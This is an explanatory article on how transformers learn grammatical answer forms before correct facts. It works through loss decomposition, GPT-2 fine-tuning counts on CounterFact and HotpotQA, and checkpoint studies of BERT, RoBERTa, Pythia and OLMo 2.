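# Two-stage learning in transformers: grammatical answers before correct facts

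## How a transformer is trained and what counts as a right answer

Two-stage learning is the tendency of transformers, the neural networks behind most current language models, to produce grammatical answers before true ones when they train on sentences that state facts. Early in training, the model may complete a sentence about a city with a word that does not fit. Later it names a city, usually the wrong one, and it names the right city only after much more training. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, followed this order when researchers trained it further on short factual prompts.

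### Next-token training

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. Given the start of a text, the network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. Training compares these probabilities with the token that comes next in the text. The loss, called cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token, and it is measured in nats. It is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for one half, and 6.9 for one in a thousand. An optimiser then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the procedure repeats over many tokens. Nobody labels any token as a matter of grammar or a matter of fact.

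The exponential of the loss, called perplexity, is easier to picture. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, describe it as the effective number of choices the model has at each token. A loss of 5.3 nats gives a perplexity of about 200, the same as if the model guessed evenly among 200 candidates.

Pretraining runs this procedure from random weights on a very large and mixed body of text. Fine-tuning continues from the pretrained weights, usually on a much smaller set of examples of one kind, and can use the same loss. A model entering fine-tuning can already write English, so any grammatical errors it makes in the first hours come from the unfamiliar task or format. Fine-tuning can also damage what a model has already learned. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small transformers on invented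 biographies and found that further training on new people quickly corrupted what the models had stored about the earlier ones.

### Attention and feed-forward layers

The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers that alternate between two kinds, and each layer adds its output to the vectors it receives.

Attention layers move information between positions in the text. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, write one unit of such a layer, an attention head, as

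attn(X) = W_V Xᵀ softmax(X W_Kᵀ W_Q x_T)

where X holds the vectors of all the tokens and x_T is the vector at the last position, from which the model predicts. The matrices W_Q and W_K produce a score for how well each token matches what the last position needs. The softmax turns the scores into weights, and W_V decides what the head copies from the tokens with high weights. The set of weights is the attention pattern.

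Feed-forward layers, also called MLPs, work on one position at a time. They multiply the vector x by a matrix W, apply a simple nonlinear function σ, and multiply the result by a second matrix to get Vᵀσ(Wx). One can read this as a lookup in which each row of W responds to some pattern in x, and the layer adds the matching row of V when that pattern is present. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) traces this reading from work in 2021 that described feed-forward layers as key-value memories to a 2023 account in which attention transports the subject and the feed-forward layers do the lookup. The paper itself studies how few parameters such a memory can need.

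*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) gives an idealised example in which a feed-forward layer combines "Michael" and "Jordan" into a single feature for the basketball player. That feature activates associated facts, such as that he plays basketball, and an attention head then moves the result to the position where the model produces the next word. The attention patterns that move the result form the recall circuit. Without them, a fact can be stored in the weights but have no effect on the answer.

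The roles of attention and feed-forward layers are less strictly separated than this description suggests. Nichani and colleagues prove that a transformer with one attention layer and one feed-forward layer can store a whole table of facts in either layer, as long as that layer has enough parameters. Trained models also seem to differ in where they store facts. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that blocking the early feed-forward layers of GPT and LLaMA models greatly harmed their factual predictions. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, blocking the early attention layers also greatly harmed them. For GPT-2, the lookup picture is a reasonable first approximation.

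### Fact triples and three grades of answer

Most experiments on factual recall represent a fact as a triple of subject, relation and answer, such as (France, capital, Paris). *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) pairs each triple with a prompt that the answer completes, such as "Paris is located in". *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) introduced CounterFact, a dataset of such triples. Its subjects and answers are entries in Wikidata, a public database of facts. Each relation has several hand-selected prompt templates, so one fact can appear in different wordings.

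Suppose the dataset gives "Beijing" as the answer to the prompt "The twin city of Wellington is ...". If a model continues with "went", the sentence is ungrammatical. "Oslo" is syntactically correct because it fits the sentence, but it makes the sentence false. "Beijing" is both syntactically and semantically correct.

The example also shows that a question can have more than one right answer. Wellington City Council dates its formal tie with Beijing to 2006 and, on its page *Sakai, Japan*, dates another sister-city agreement to 1994. The ACT Government lists a third, with Canberra, from 2016. A model that answers "Sakai" is correct, but a scoring script that looks for "Beijing" will count the answer as an error. In practice, an answer counts as semantically correct if it matches the one in the dataset. This problem doesn't arise for relations with a single answer, such as birthplace, and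 Nichani and colleagues limit their theory to those.

A right answer does not always show that a model has learned a fact. A model might complete "Paris is the capital of ..." because that exact string appeared many times in its training text. Zucchet and colleagues call this memorization, and reserve the word "knowledge" for information that a model can use independently of the wording it was trained on. They wrote 25 sentence templates for each kind of fact. For every invented person, they trained the model on 20 of these and tested it on the remaining five, so it could not succeed by repeating a sentence about that person from its training text.

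The grades are also limited because they depend only on the word the model outputs. If the model gives Oslo a probability of 30% and Beijing, the correct answer, 29%, it is marked wrong, just as it would be if it had never associated Beijing with Wellington. The loss is lower in the first case, so it is a better measure for following training.

### Splitting the loss

Call the set of answers that a relation allows its answer type. For "twin city of" the answer type is all cities. The chain rule of probability says that the probability of Beijing equals the total probability that the model gives to cities, multiplied by Beijing's share of that total. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

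−log p(answer) = [−log p(answer type)] + [−log p(answer given answer type)]

The first term measures how far the model is from naming any city, and the second measures how badly it chooses among cities. Nichani and colleagues plot the first term separately as the "relation-only loss", which treats every answer valid for the relation as correct. In their example, a model with a low first term and a high second term is asked for the capital of France and names the capital of a random country.

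Predicting a word in two steps is an older idea than the transformer. In *Classes for Fast Maximum Entropy Training*, Goodman sped up a language model by having it predict a word's class and then the word itself. *Efficient softmax approximation for GPUs* (2016) gives the same factorisation for neural networks. Closer to the present case, *Building Language Models for Text with Named Entities* (2018) combines a model that predicts the type of the next word with another that uses the type to predict the actual name. These systems have the two steps built in, whereas for an ordinary transformer the split is only a way of interpreting its output.

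In a made-up example with 200 possible cities, every city name is a single token and each city is the right answer equally often.

| What the model's probabilities look like | First term | Second term | Loss | Effective choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 50,257 tokens equally likely | 5.5 | 5.3 | 10.8 | 50,257 |
| The 200 cities equally likely, nothing else possible | 0 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 200 |
| The right city certain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

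Learning the answer type alone lowers the loss by 5.5 nats, slightly more than half of the total, and a model can do this without learning anything about Wellington. These figures are illustrative, not measured. Many city names take several tokens, and a pretrained model should start well below 10.8 nats because it already assigns higher probability to nouns and names after such a prompt.

The 5.3 nats in the middle row are an instance of what Zucchet and colleagues call the no-knowledge baseline: the lowest loss reachable by a model that knows how answers are distributed for each relation but nothing about any subject. Such a model can bring the first term to zero. Its second term can fall no further, on average, than the entropy of the answers,

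−Σ p(a given r) log p(a given r)

where r is the relation and the sum runs over the answers a that it allows. If all the answers are equally common, the entropy is just the logarithm of their number. Zucchet and colleagues drew each person's university from a list of 200, which gives the same 5.3 nats as the made-up cities. Their biographies contain five other attributes, among them birthplaces from a list of 800 cities and birth dates from some 74,000 combinations of day, month and year, and the average over all six comes to about 6.8 nats. To make the comparison fair they add up the loss over all the tokens of an answer instead of averaging it. In their runs the loss stayed close to the baseline for a while before it fell below.

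The baseline is lower when some answers are more common than others. Suppose one of the 200 cities is the right answer to half of the questions and the other 199 share the rest equally. The entropy of the answers is then 3.3 nats, so a model that has learned only this imbalance would have a loss well below 5.3. By always naming the common city, it would also get half of the questions right without any information about the subjects. Judging a model's knowledge from its loss curve therefore requires the actual distribution of answers, not just the number of possible answers.

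### How loosely "syntax" and "semantics" fit

The names "syntax" and "semantics", often used for the two terms and the two stages, fit badly because the first term also depends on meaning. "The twin city of Wellington is beautiful" is grammatical, but its last word is not a city. To put all its probability on cities, a model has to learn something about what "twin city" means. Applying the chain rule again splits the first term into a loss for being ungrammatical and a loss for choosing a grammatical word of the wrong kind. A grammar checker measures only the first of these, so an experiment that scores grammar and one that scores answer type can place the end of the first stage at different points in the same training run.

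Other papers separate syntax from knowledge differently. Pan and colleagues define syntax as the grammar or template that turns a piece of knowledge into a sentence, and knowledge as whatever the sentence conveys. *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (2026) separates the form of constructions such as "let alone" from their meaning, so its main comparison involves no facts about named subjects. It finds that Pythia-12b, a model with public checkpoints (copies of the weights from many points in training), learned the form first. The order is less clear in *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?* (2026), which compares scores on grammar tests with scores on the meaning of verbs. Models trained on speech addressed to children kept the highest ratio of semantic to syntactic scores throughout, though the paper cautions that this depends on how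 it measured syntax. Results of this kind rule out a general law that syntax comes before semantics, but they do not contradict a two-stage account of factual recall, since knowing what a verb means is different from knowing Wellington's twin city.

The narrower question is why the first term of the loss falls before the second. Part of the answer is arithmetic. The second term cannot be negative, so the total loss can never be smaller than the first term, and a model cannot give Beijing a high probability without giving cities as a group at least as much. But this does not require a period in which the model puts nearly all its probability on cities without favoring any one of them. For example, a model could put half its probability on Beijing and spread the other half evenly over the whole vocabulary. Its first term would be about 0.69 nats and its second almost zero, so it would have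 nearly finished choosing among cities before it had finished excluding everything else. The loss function allows learning in this order, but when models are trained on facts, the first term tends to fall first.

A transformer may learn to give grammatical answers before correct facts because the facts are harder to learn, or because fewer training sentences bear on them. *Humans and transformer LMs* (2026) describes the same ambiguity in the order in which language models learn different linguistic constructions. That order fits theories that a learner needs simpler abstractions before it can learn complex structures. But some constructions are also more frequent than others, and the paper concedes that this alone could produce the order, so the order can't be used to argue for those theories.

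## The GPT-2 experiments that show the two stages

Gong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Structure*, fine-tuned GPT-2 on two sets of factual questions and checked its answers during training. Most of their paper is mathematics meant to prove why a transformer might learn simple features before complicated ones, and the experiment motivates it with a case where this seemed to happen. Their counts support the idea that GPT-2 learned to give grammatical answers before correct ones, but they also show that it had very little grammar left to learn.

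### The two training runs

The first run used CounterFact, which has 21,919 questions in three wordings each, or 65,757 examples. Gong and colleagues trained for 200 epochs, or full passes through the examples, with 32 examples per update. That is about 2,055 updates per epoch and 411,000 in total. They used AdamW, a common variant of gradient descent that scales the step for each weight separately, and set the learning rate, which controls the size of the steps, to 5 × 10⁻⁶. The run needed only one RTX 3090, a gaming graphics card, so other groups could repeat it cheaply.

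The second run used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require a reader to combine several facts. An invented example is "Where was the director of this film born?" The version they chose has 13,530 examples, about a fifth as many as CounterFact, so an epoch takes about 423 updates at the same batch size. They tracked the loss over 60 epochs.

### How the answers were scored

Gong and colleagues used spaCy, a Python library for analysing text, to check grammar automatically. One of its small English models labels each word as a noun, verb, preposition and so on, and a script can use these labels to test basic structures such as the use of articles and prepositions. This test should reject "The twin city of Wellington is went", but it does not check whether an answer belongs to the right answer type.

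The check is probably lenient as well. Software of this kind sometimes mislabels words, especially in sentences full of names, so a strict check would wrongly flag at least a few of the 65,757 answers. This one wrongly flagged none from epoch 5 to epoch 10, which suggests that it catches only gross errors.

Scoring facts is simpler. An answer counts as semantically correct if the model's output contains the dataset's single-token answer. The paper includes a table with a count for grammar at every early epoch, but for facts it reports only whether most answers were right at a few chosen points, so the second stage is much less well documented than the first.

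### From epoch 1 to epoch 100

The number of ungrammatical answers fell quickly on both datasets.

| Epoch | CounterFact, ungrammatical | Share of 65,757 | HotpotQA, ungrammatical | Share of 13,530 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 | 2.5% | 219 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 9 | 0.01% | 29 | 0.2% |
| 3 | 2 | under 0.01% | 19 | 0.1% |
| 4 | 1 | under 0.01% | 15 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0.05% |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0.05% |
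| 7 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0.04% |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Gong and colleagues write in their appendix that many of the CounterFact answers at epoch 1 were both ungrammatical and factually wrong. By epoch 5 the training loss had dropped markedly and every answer passed the grammar check, but most answers were still wrong. By epoch 100 the loss was low and most answers matched the dataset. The pattern was the same on HotpotQA, where every answer was grammatical at epoch 8 and most were correct at epoch 40.

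They liken epochs 1 to 5 of the CounterFact run to their theory's elementary stage, in which a model learns only the easy features, and epochs 6 to 100 to the specialized stage, in which it learns the hard ones. In an earlier version of the paper, they made the stronger claim that these periods correspond to the theoretical stages. That version had no grammar counts, so readers had to rely on the loss curve and some sample answers.

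The boundary at epoch 5 is somewhat arbitrary. It marks when the last ungrammatical answer disappeared, but only nine remained at epoch 2. If the threshold were 99.9% of answers being grammatical, the first stage would end at epoch 2 on CounterFact and at epoch 5 on HotpotQA.

Counting in epochs also makes learning on HotpotQA look slower than it was. If the counts come from the end of each epoch, GPT-2 had received about 2,100 updates by epoch 5 of HotpotQA, and 0.05% of its answers were ungrammatical. After a similar number of updates on CounterFact, it had just finished the first epoch, and 2.5% of its answers were ungrammatical.

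It is harder to tell how long the second stage took. The researchers chose to present results from epoch 100 on CounterFact (about 205,000 updates) and epoch 40 on HotpotQA (about 17,000), but most answers may have become correct well before then.

### Learned facts or memorised prompts

Gong and colleagues very probably tested GPT-2 on the same prompts they trained it on. They mention no separate test set, and the rows of both grammar tables add up to the full datasets. By epoch 100, the model had seen each prompt a hundred times and each CounterFact fact three hundred times, so it could have answered correctly by remembering which word follows which string. Its correct answers would mean more if the questions had come from outside its training data.

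*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* introduced CounterFact to help distinguish knowing a fact from saying it, because fine-tuning can teach a model to parrot one particular sentence. A model that knows a fact should still give it when the question is rephrased, and learning the fact should leave other facts unchanged. CounterFact provides different wordings for testing the first of these, but Gong and colleagues apparently trained on all three. Training on two and testing on the third would have been a simple check, close to what Zucchet and colleagues did with their 25 templates. Gong and colleagues also didn't report whether 200 epochs of fine-tuning damaged anything else GPT-2 had learned.

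Memorisation seems even more likely in the HotpotQA run, because questions that combine several facts are hard for a model as small as GPT-2. Forty passes over 13,530 such questions probably did not teach it to work out most of the answers.

It is also unclear which answers GPT-2 was learning. CounterFact is designed to test methods that change a fact inside a model, so each record contains the true answer and a false one for the edit to install. Gong and colleagues don't say which they used. They describe wrong predictions as "inconsistent with the true answers", which suggests the real facts, but "true" may simply mean whatever answer the dataset marks as the target. They name a public code repository, and the code that loads the answers would show which they used.

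If the experiments used the true answers, some of the facts had probably appeared in GPT-2's pretraining data. Part of the second stage would then consist of reproducing those facts in a new format, and the model would have had less to store than the size of the dataset suggests. If the experiments used the false answers, pretraining could only have hindered learning. Every "semantically correct" answer would be a false statement that GPT-2 had learned from the prompts, so the second stage would be memorisation by design.

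By epoch 5, GPT-2 had trained on each CounterFact fact up to fifteen times. All its answers were grammatical, but most were still wrong, and some of the correct ones may simply have been common answers. So even if the second stage is pure memorisation, this model took much longer to store the particular answers than to get their form right. The experiment shows this for one model and two datasets, and is weak evidence about knowledge in the stricter sense that Zucchet and colleagues use.

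The experiment also cannot separate the difficulty of facts from their rarity. In each epoch, all 65,757 CounterFact examples give GPT-2 practice at completing a prompt grammatically, but only three give it practice at naming the twin city of Wellington. A model could learn grammatical answers first just because it gets far more practice at them. Gong and colleagues distinguish their theory from accounts of this kind. They attribute the stages to a division of features into easy and hard ones, whereas Pan and colleagues argue that models learn frequent patterns before rare ones. The CounterFact run fits both accounts equally well. Deciding between them would require varying how often each fact appears while keeping the facts equally hard.

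### How much grammar GPT-2 had left to learn

In the introduction to their revised paper, Gong and colleagues write that "most" predictions at epoch 1 are both ungrammatical and wrong, while in the appendix they write "many". Their table lists 1,630 ungrammatical answers out of 65,757, so about 97.5% already passed the spaCy grammar check. On HotpotQA the figure was 98.4%. By this measure, "most" is incorrect and "many" is generous. A human reader might reject some answers that spaCy accepts, which would narrow the gap. But the table is the paper's only systematic measurement of grammar, and it shows that the first stage was nearly over by the time of the first measurement.

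So few errors can hardly explain the drop in loss between epochs 1 and 5. Suppose, for illustration, that the average loss fell by one nat. If the whole improvement came from the 1,630 prompts with ungrammatical answers, the loss on each would have had to fall by about 40 nats. The model would initially have had to give the right answer a probability of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ or less, which is implausible for an ordinary name. Most of the improvement must have come from prompts that GPT-2 was already completing grammatically.

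Some of that improvement may still have been in grammar. A model whose top answer fits the sentence can still put half of its probability on words that don't fit, and the loss falls as that share shrinks. The loss would also fall if the model learned that the prompt calls for a city, which cities are common answers, or a first batch of facts. Gong and colleagues plot only the total loss. Splitting it into the two terms described earlier would show how much of the drop came from finding the answer type.

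The high pass rate is unsurprising, since GPT-2 had already learned English in pretraining. But it still had to learn to answer these prompts with a name straight away. Given "Paris is located in", a model trained on ordinary text might well continue with "the", as in "the north of France". This is grammatical, but if the output stops after one word, the sentence is incomplete and doesn't give the answer. Fine-tuning could quickly teach the model to put the name first, and a grammar checker would count this as better grammar. The elementary stage in these runs may therefore mostly consist of learning the answer format.

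A grammar score for GPT-2 before any fine-tuning would help to test this explanation. The tables begin at epoch 1, which Gong and colleagues call the initial time without specifying whether they measured before or after the first pass through the data. If they measured before it, pretraining alone had brought GPT-2 to 97.5% on CounterFact. If they measured after it, the model had already made about 2,055 updates, and a larger adjustment may have happened before the first measurement. Either way, GPT-2 did not start learning grammar and facts at the same time, which happens only when a model starts from random weights.

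## Whether the same order appears in training from scratch

Researchers study when models learn grammar by testing checkpoints of models trained from random weights. These studies generally find that a model learns most English grammar in a small part of its training and keeps learning facts for much longer. But models acquire some world knowledge about as early as grammar, and they may never learn some parts of grammar.

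### Testing grammar with pairs of sentences

Most of these studies use the grammar test that *BLiMP* (2019) introduced. It consists of pairs of English sentences that differ by a word or a short phrase. One sentence is acceptable, such as "These casseroles disgust Kayla", and the other is not, such as "These casseroles disgusts Kayla". A model gets a pair right if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. The pairs fall into 67 sets. Some test everyday rules such as subject-verb agreement, while others test subtler ones, such as the rule that allows "Which bikes is John fixing?" but not "Which is John fixing bikes?"

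BLiMP scores and the grammar counts for GPT-2 measure different things. Gong and colleagues checked the words that the model output, whereas BLiMP supplies two sentences and only compares their probabilities. A model can correctly prefer "disgust" to "disgusts" while giving most of its probability to a third word that makes no sense there. But BLiMP covers many constructions that don't come up in one-word answers about cities.

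The format of a knowledge test affects any comparison with grammar. An untrained model scores about 50% when it chooses between two sentences, but near zero when it has to fill a blank with the exact word from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. A model could therefore learn grammar and facts at the same pace and still seem to learn facts later, because researchers tested facts in the harder format.

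### Early evidence from RoBERTa

In *Probing Across Time*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) tracked both kinds of learning in RoBERTa, a masked language model with 125 million parameters. RoBERTa learns by filling in hidden words from the text on both sides, instead of predicting the next token. The researchers trained it from random weights for a million updates, nearly three passes through 46 billion tokens of text. They saved about 62 checkpoints and recorded when each test score reached 97% of its maximum.

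One group of tests used simple classifiers to read grammatical labels, such as parts of speech, from the model's internal vectors. Scores on these tests reached the 97% point after 20% of training, and scores on BLiMP reached it after 36%. Most tests of facts and common sense took more than half of training. One item in the fact tests was "Humphrey Cobb was a ... and novelist", where the model had to rank "screenwriter" above every other word in its vocabulary.

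The order stayed the same when Liu and colleagues trained only on Wikipedia, news or stories, and when they varied the amount of text from 4 to 36 gigabytes. The choice of text affected how models learned facts more than how they learned anything else. A model trained on stories learned facts very slowly, probably because stories rarely mention them.

These percentages show when learning was nearly finished, not when it began. If a score is still rising slowly at the end of training, its 97% point comes late, even if the model learned a lot in the first few thousand updates. The fact tests also used the harder format. One of them does not fit the pattern, as scores on T-REx, a set of facts from Wikipedia, levelled off quickly. Liu and colleagues use this to explain a conflicting result from 2020. Chiang and colleagues, who tested facts only with part of T-REx, had found that factual knowledge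 in a similar model, ALBERT, did not generally improve as pretraining went on. The early plateau could mean that a model learns these facts early, or that it learns the most common answers and then stops improving.

### Blocking syntactic attention in BERT

Models learn some grammar suddenly. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, trained three copies of BERT, an earlier masked model, from different random weights. In a trained BERT, some attention heads focus on grammatically related words. In "builds ugly nests", for example, one head might link "nests" to the adjective and another to the verb. This pattern appeared abruptly in all three runs, as the loss fell steeply between 20,000 and 30,000 updates. BLiMP accuracy began to rise soon afterwards.

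To date these changes, the researchers looked for the time t at which a curve f accelerates most, comparing its change over the next Δ updates with its change over the previous Δ:

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

Even a smooth curve has a point where this expression is largest, so a maximum alone doesn't prove that a jump took place. But the jumps are visible in the curves, and they remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with continuous measures.

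The timing suggests that the new attention pattern caused the improvement on BLiMP, but both could have had some other cause. Chen and colleagues therefore intervened in the training by adding a term to the loss:

L = L_MLM + λ Σ γ(x_i, x_j)

Here L_MLM is the ordinary loss for filling in hidden words. The sum runs over pairs of grammatically connected words, and γ is the largest attention weight between the two. A positive λ penalises attention between such words, and a negative λ rewards it. The table gives the results after 100,000 updates, along with an average score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks for which the researchers fine-tuned each model. This was about 13 billion tokens of training. (The paper prints 13 million, but each update used 256 sequences of 512 tokens.)

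| Attention between grammatically connected words | Loss | BLiMP | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 updates only | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Syntactic attention probably helps BERT with some of the grammar in BLiMP, but BERT seems able to handle much of the rest in another way. This is a weaker claim than Chen and colleagues' conclusion that syntactic attention is necessary for grammatical ability. Penalising it throughout training lowered the BLiMP score from 0.74 to 0.67. That is 0.17 above guessing rather than 0.24, so about 70% of the measured ability remained. Rewarding syntactic attention did not raise the score, and across ordinary runs the strength of the pattern did not predict how capable the model was.

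The experiment also suggests that grammar need not come first. When the researchers penalised syntactic attention, the loss dropped early, at around 6,000 updates, well before ordinary BERT develops syntactic attention. They compare what the model had learned by then to a bag of words, which captures which words occur together but not how they are arranged. A model in this state might connect "Wellington" with "New Zealand" before it could put the two in a sentence, but this is only a guess because Chen and colleagues did not test factual recall.

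### How many tokens grammar takes

Later studies mostly use models that predict the next token, as GPT-2 does, and measure training in tokens. Models learn word endings first. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared the probabilities of pairs such as "I love books." and "I love book." at 27 checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The models began to favour the right form by about 100 million tokens, and the preference levelled off after 1 to 10 billion. *A Systematic Assessment of Language Models with Linguistic Minimal Pairs in Chinese* (2024) reports a similar start for Pythia-type models trained on Chinese. For most kinds of grammar, accuracy barely improved over the first 100 million tokens and then climbed steeply.

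Models take longer to learn to write whole sentences. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) scored the acceptability of a model's own writing, which is closer to what Gong and colleagues measured. The score jumped between 5 and 13 billion training tokens, when the model began to produce well-formed prose. Its scores on tests of world knowledge and common sense did not jump in that period.

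*Enhancing Linguistic Competence of Language Models through Pre-training with Language Learning Tasks* (2026) found large improvements on BLiMP in the first 20 to 30 billion tokens and a plateau at around 50 billion. RoBERTa's 36% of training is about 46 billion tokens, which is close, but masked training is different enough that the match may be a coincidence.

Abilities beyond grammar can take many times as long to learn. According to *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026), OLMo 2, another family of models with public checkpoints, passed 80% on BLiMP within 25 billion tokens. It needed at least 300 billion to stay above chance on questions about a character with a false belief, such as someone who did not see another person move an object. These questions require reasoning about a story, so the result is little evidence of how long it takes to learn a fact.

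"Early" is therefore better measured in tokens than as a share of training. Fifty billion tokens is a sixth of the 300 billion in Pythia's training data, but 1% of the 5 trillion in the first and main stage of training for the largest OLMo 2 model. Even token counts don't carry over exactly between model families. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues found that learning of word endings levelled off between 10 and 100 billion tokens in OLMo 3, later than in Pythia.

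Averages also hide the kinds of grammar that models get wrong. *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (2026) tracked accuracy on each of the 67 BLiMP sets while training a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters on 10 billion tokens. On some sets the model finished well below 50%, so it usually gave the unacceptable sentence a higher probability. On one of these, accuracy rose early in training and then gradually fell. Ten billion tokens is a short run compared with those above, and longer training might correct some of these errors, but too little training can't easily explain a score that falls as training continues. In the Chinese models, accuracy on many kinds of grammar dipped shortly after 100 million tokens and then recovered.

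The difficulties are probably not random. *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models* (2021) found that different models learn the grammatical rules BLiMP tests in a similar order, and that the choice of training text only slightly affects this order. A model on its BLiMP plateau has learned most of the common rules, but it may get a few others wrong until training ends.

### Knowledge that comes as early as grammar

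*Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* compared Pythia-12b's scores on BLiMP and two tests of knowledge at 19 checkpoints. COMPS tests knowledge of the properties of concepts, and EWoK tests knowledge of the world, including how physical objects relate to each other. BLiMP scores levelled off early, as the researchers expected. COMPS scores did too, while EWoK scores rose more gradually.

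The COMPS results make it harder to claim that models clearly learn grammar before knowledge. COMPS tests knowledge in much the same way that BLiMP tests grammar. Both use pairs of similar sentences, and guessing scores 50% on both. A COMPS item might pair "A robin can fly" with "A trout can fly" (an invented example), and the model has to give the true sentence the higher probability. When the tests are this similar, much of the delay between grammar and knowledge disappears. EWoK scores did lag behind, but guessing scores only 25% on EWoK, so part of the lag may come from a stricter test.

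*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) groups word meaning with grammar, as part of getting the form of language right, but groups general conceptual knowledge with world knowledge and reasoning. COMPS seems to belong in the second group. The order would still hold if such knowledge counted as part of language, on the grounds that anyone who knows the word "robin" knows that robins fly. But if "grammar" includes whatever a model learns early, then grammar comes first by definition.

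Learning words and learning grammar may be hard to separate. *Subword models struggle with word learning, but surprisal hides it* (2025) found that in models that split text into pieces of words, as GPT-2 does, scores on tests of word knowledge correlated strongly with scores on more than half of the BLiMP phenomena. The correlation was much weaker in models that read one character at a time, so how closely the two develop together depends partly on how the text is split.

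Frequency could explain why a model learns the properties in COMPS before a fact such as the twin city of Wellington, since many more sentences are relevant to those properties. If frequency is the reason, the distinction between grammar and meaning would matter less than it first appears to.

### Meaning that comes long after form

Most of the same paper is about four English constructions: "let alone", "much less", "not to mention" and "never mind". A reader can infer from "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one" that the tiny rock is easier to lift. The researchers tested whether the construction shifts a model's probabilities towards "easier" and away from "harder", compared with the same sentence containing "or". They also swapped the sizes, so that the construction implied something false about rocks. A model that had learned only that huge rocks are heavy would fail on these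 sentences. To test form, they put the constructions where they don't belong, as in "I could lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one".

Pythia-12b reached its best score on form much earlier than on meaning. Its scores on BLiMP and COMPS had both levelled off well before its meaning score rose above chance, but the meaning score reached an average of 96.5% by the end of training. The model learned "let alone", the most frequent and least ambiguous of the four constructions, more steadily than the other three, whose scores peaked later. Two Ettin models, with 400 million and 1 billion parameters, gave broadly similar results over roughly their first 400 billion tokens, but their curves were much noisier.

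From one Pythia checkpoint to the next, gains in form were almost uncorrelated with gains in meaning, so there is no sign that learning a construction's form triggers learning its meaning. Gains in meaning correlated moderately (0.48) with gains on EWoK's questions about physical relations.

Models with fewer than about 400 million parameters generally scored no better than chance on meaning, however much text they had trained on. The smallest GPT-2 finished its pretraining with 99.3% on form and 61.7% on meaning. The paper cautions that its tests of form and meaning draw on different abilities, and that better tests might detect meaning earlier. Its own test detected meaning in smaller models than previous tests had.

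Shirin Abkenar and colleagues conclude that Pythia's semantic competence matures only after 100 billion tokens, but their work is weaker evidence that models learn meaning late. They measured how similar a word's internal vector at each checkpoint was to its vector at the final one. The two are identical at the end by definition, and the measure tracks when the vectors stop changing, which may be long after the model has learned to use the words correctly.

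### Guessing before knowing, in models up to 32 billion parameters

In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested larger models on questions such as "Between France and Brazil, which country is larger?" They compared the probabilities of the two names and did not test grammar. Both names are countries, so the question already fixes the answer type, and the results concern only the second term of the loss, the choice among possible answers.

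They first trained models about the size of GPT-2, with 163 million parameters, from random weights on 1.1 billion tokens of ordinary text mixed with varying amounts of sentences that compare two countries. At each checkpoint, they used logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to predict which name the language model would choose from how often each name had appeared in the training text so far, its position in the question, and the country's true size. They then removed one factor at a time to see how much worse the predictions became.

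Early in training, the language model tended to choose the more frequent name. Later it favoured a position, consistently leaning towards either the first name or the last, and later still it chose the larger country. How far it got depended on how much of the training data consisted of comparison sentences. With none or only 0.01%, the model stayed in the position phase. With 0.1%, it went through all three phases. With 1%, it went straight from frequency to the correct answer, so the position phase is not necessary. When the researchers made all countries about equally frequent, the frequency phase nearly disappeared and the model began choosing correctly earlier.

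These small models may have reached the correct phase partly by memorisation, because the test used the same countries and wording as the training sentences. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this risk. The OLMo 2 models are a check on this because they trained without any added comparison sentences. On country area, they went through the phases in the same order, but the models with 1 and 7 billion parameters never got past the position phase. The 13-billion model began to choose correctly at about 1 trillion tokens, and the 32-billion model at about 400 billion.

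The researchers then tested the largest model on nine kinds of comparison, each in both directions, such as "larger" and "smaller". At 9 billion tokens, frequency was the best predictor of its choices in 15 of the 18 cases. These included eight of the nine cases where the correct answer was the name with the smaller value. The more frequent name is usually wrong in those cases, so the model's choices did not simply reflect early knowledge of the facts. Even this model had difficulty learning the correct answer on some comparisons.

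These results add a step to the two-stage account. After a model learns to answer with a country, but before it learns the right one, it can go through a period of naming a famous one. Chan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.62 between a country's area and its frequency in the training text, both on logarithmic scales, so choosing the more famous country is a decent way to guess which is larger. The position phase is less relevant here, because a prompt such as "The twin city of Wellington is ..." contains no candidate answers.

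### Separate stages or different speeds

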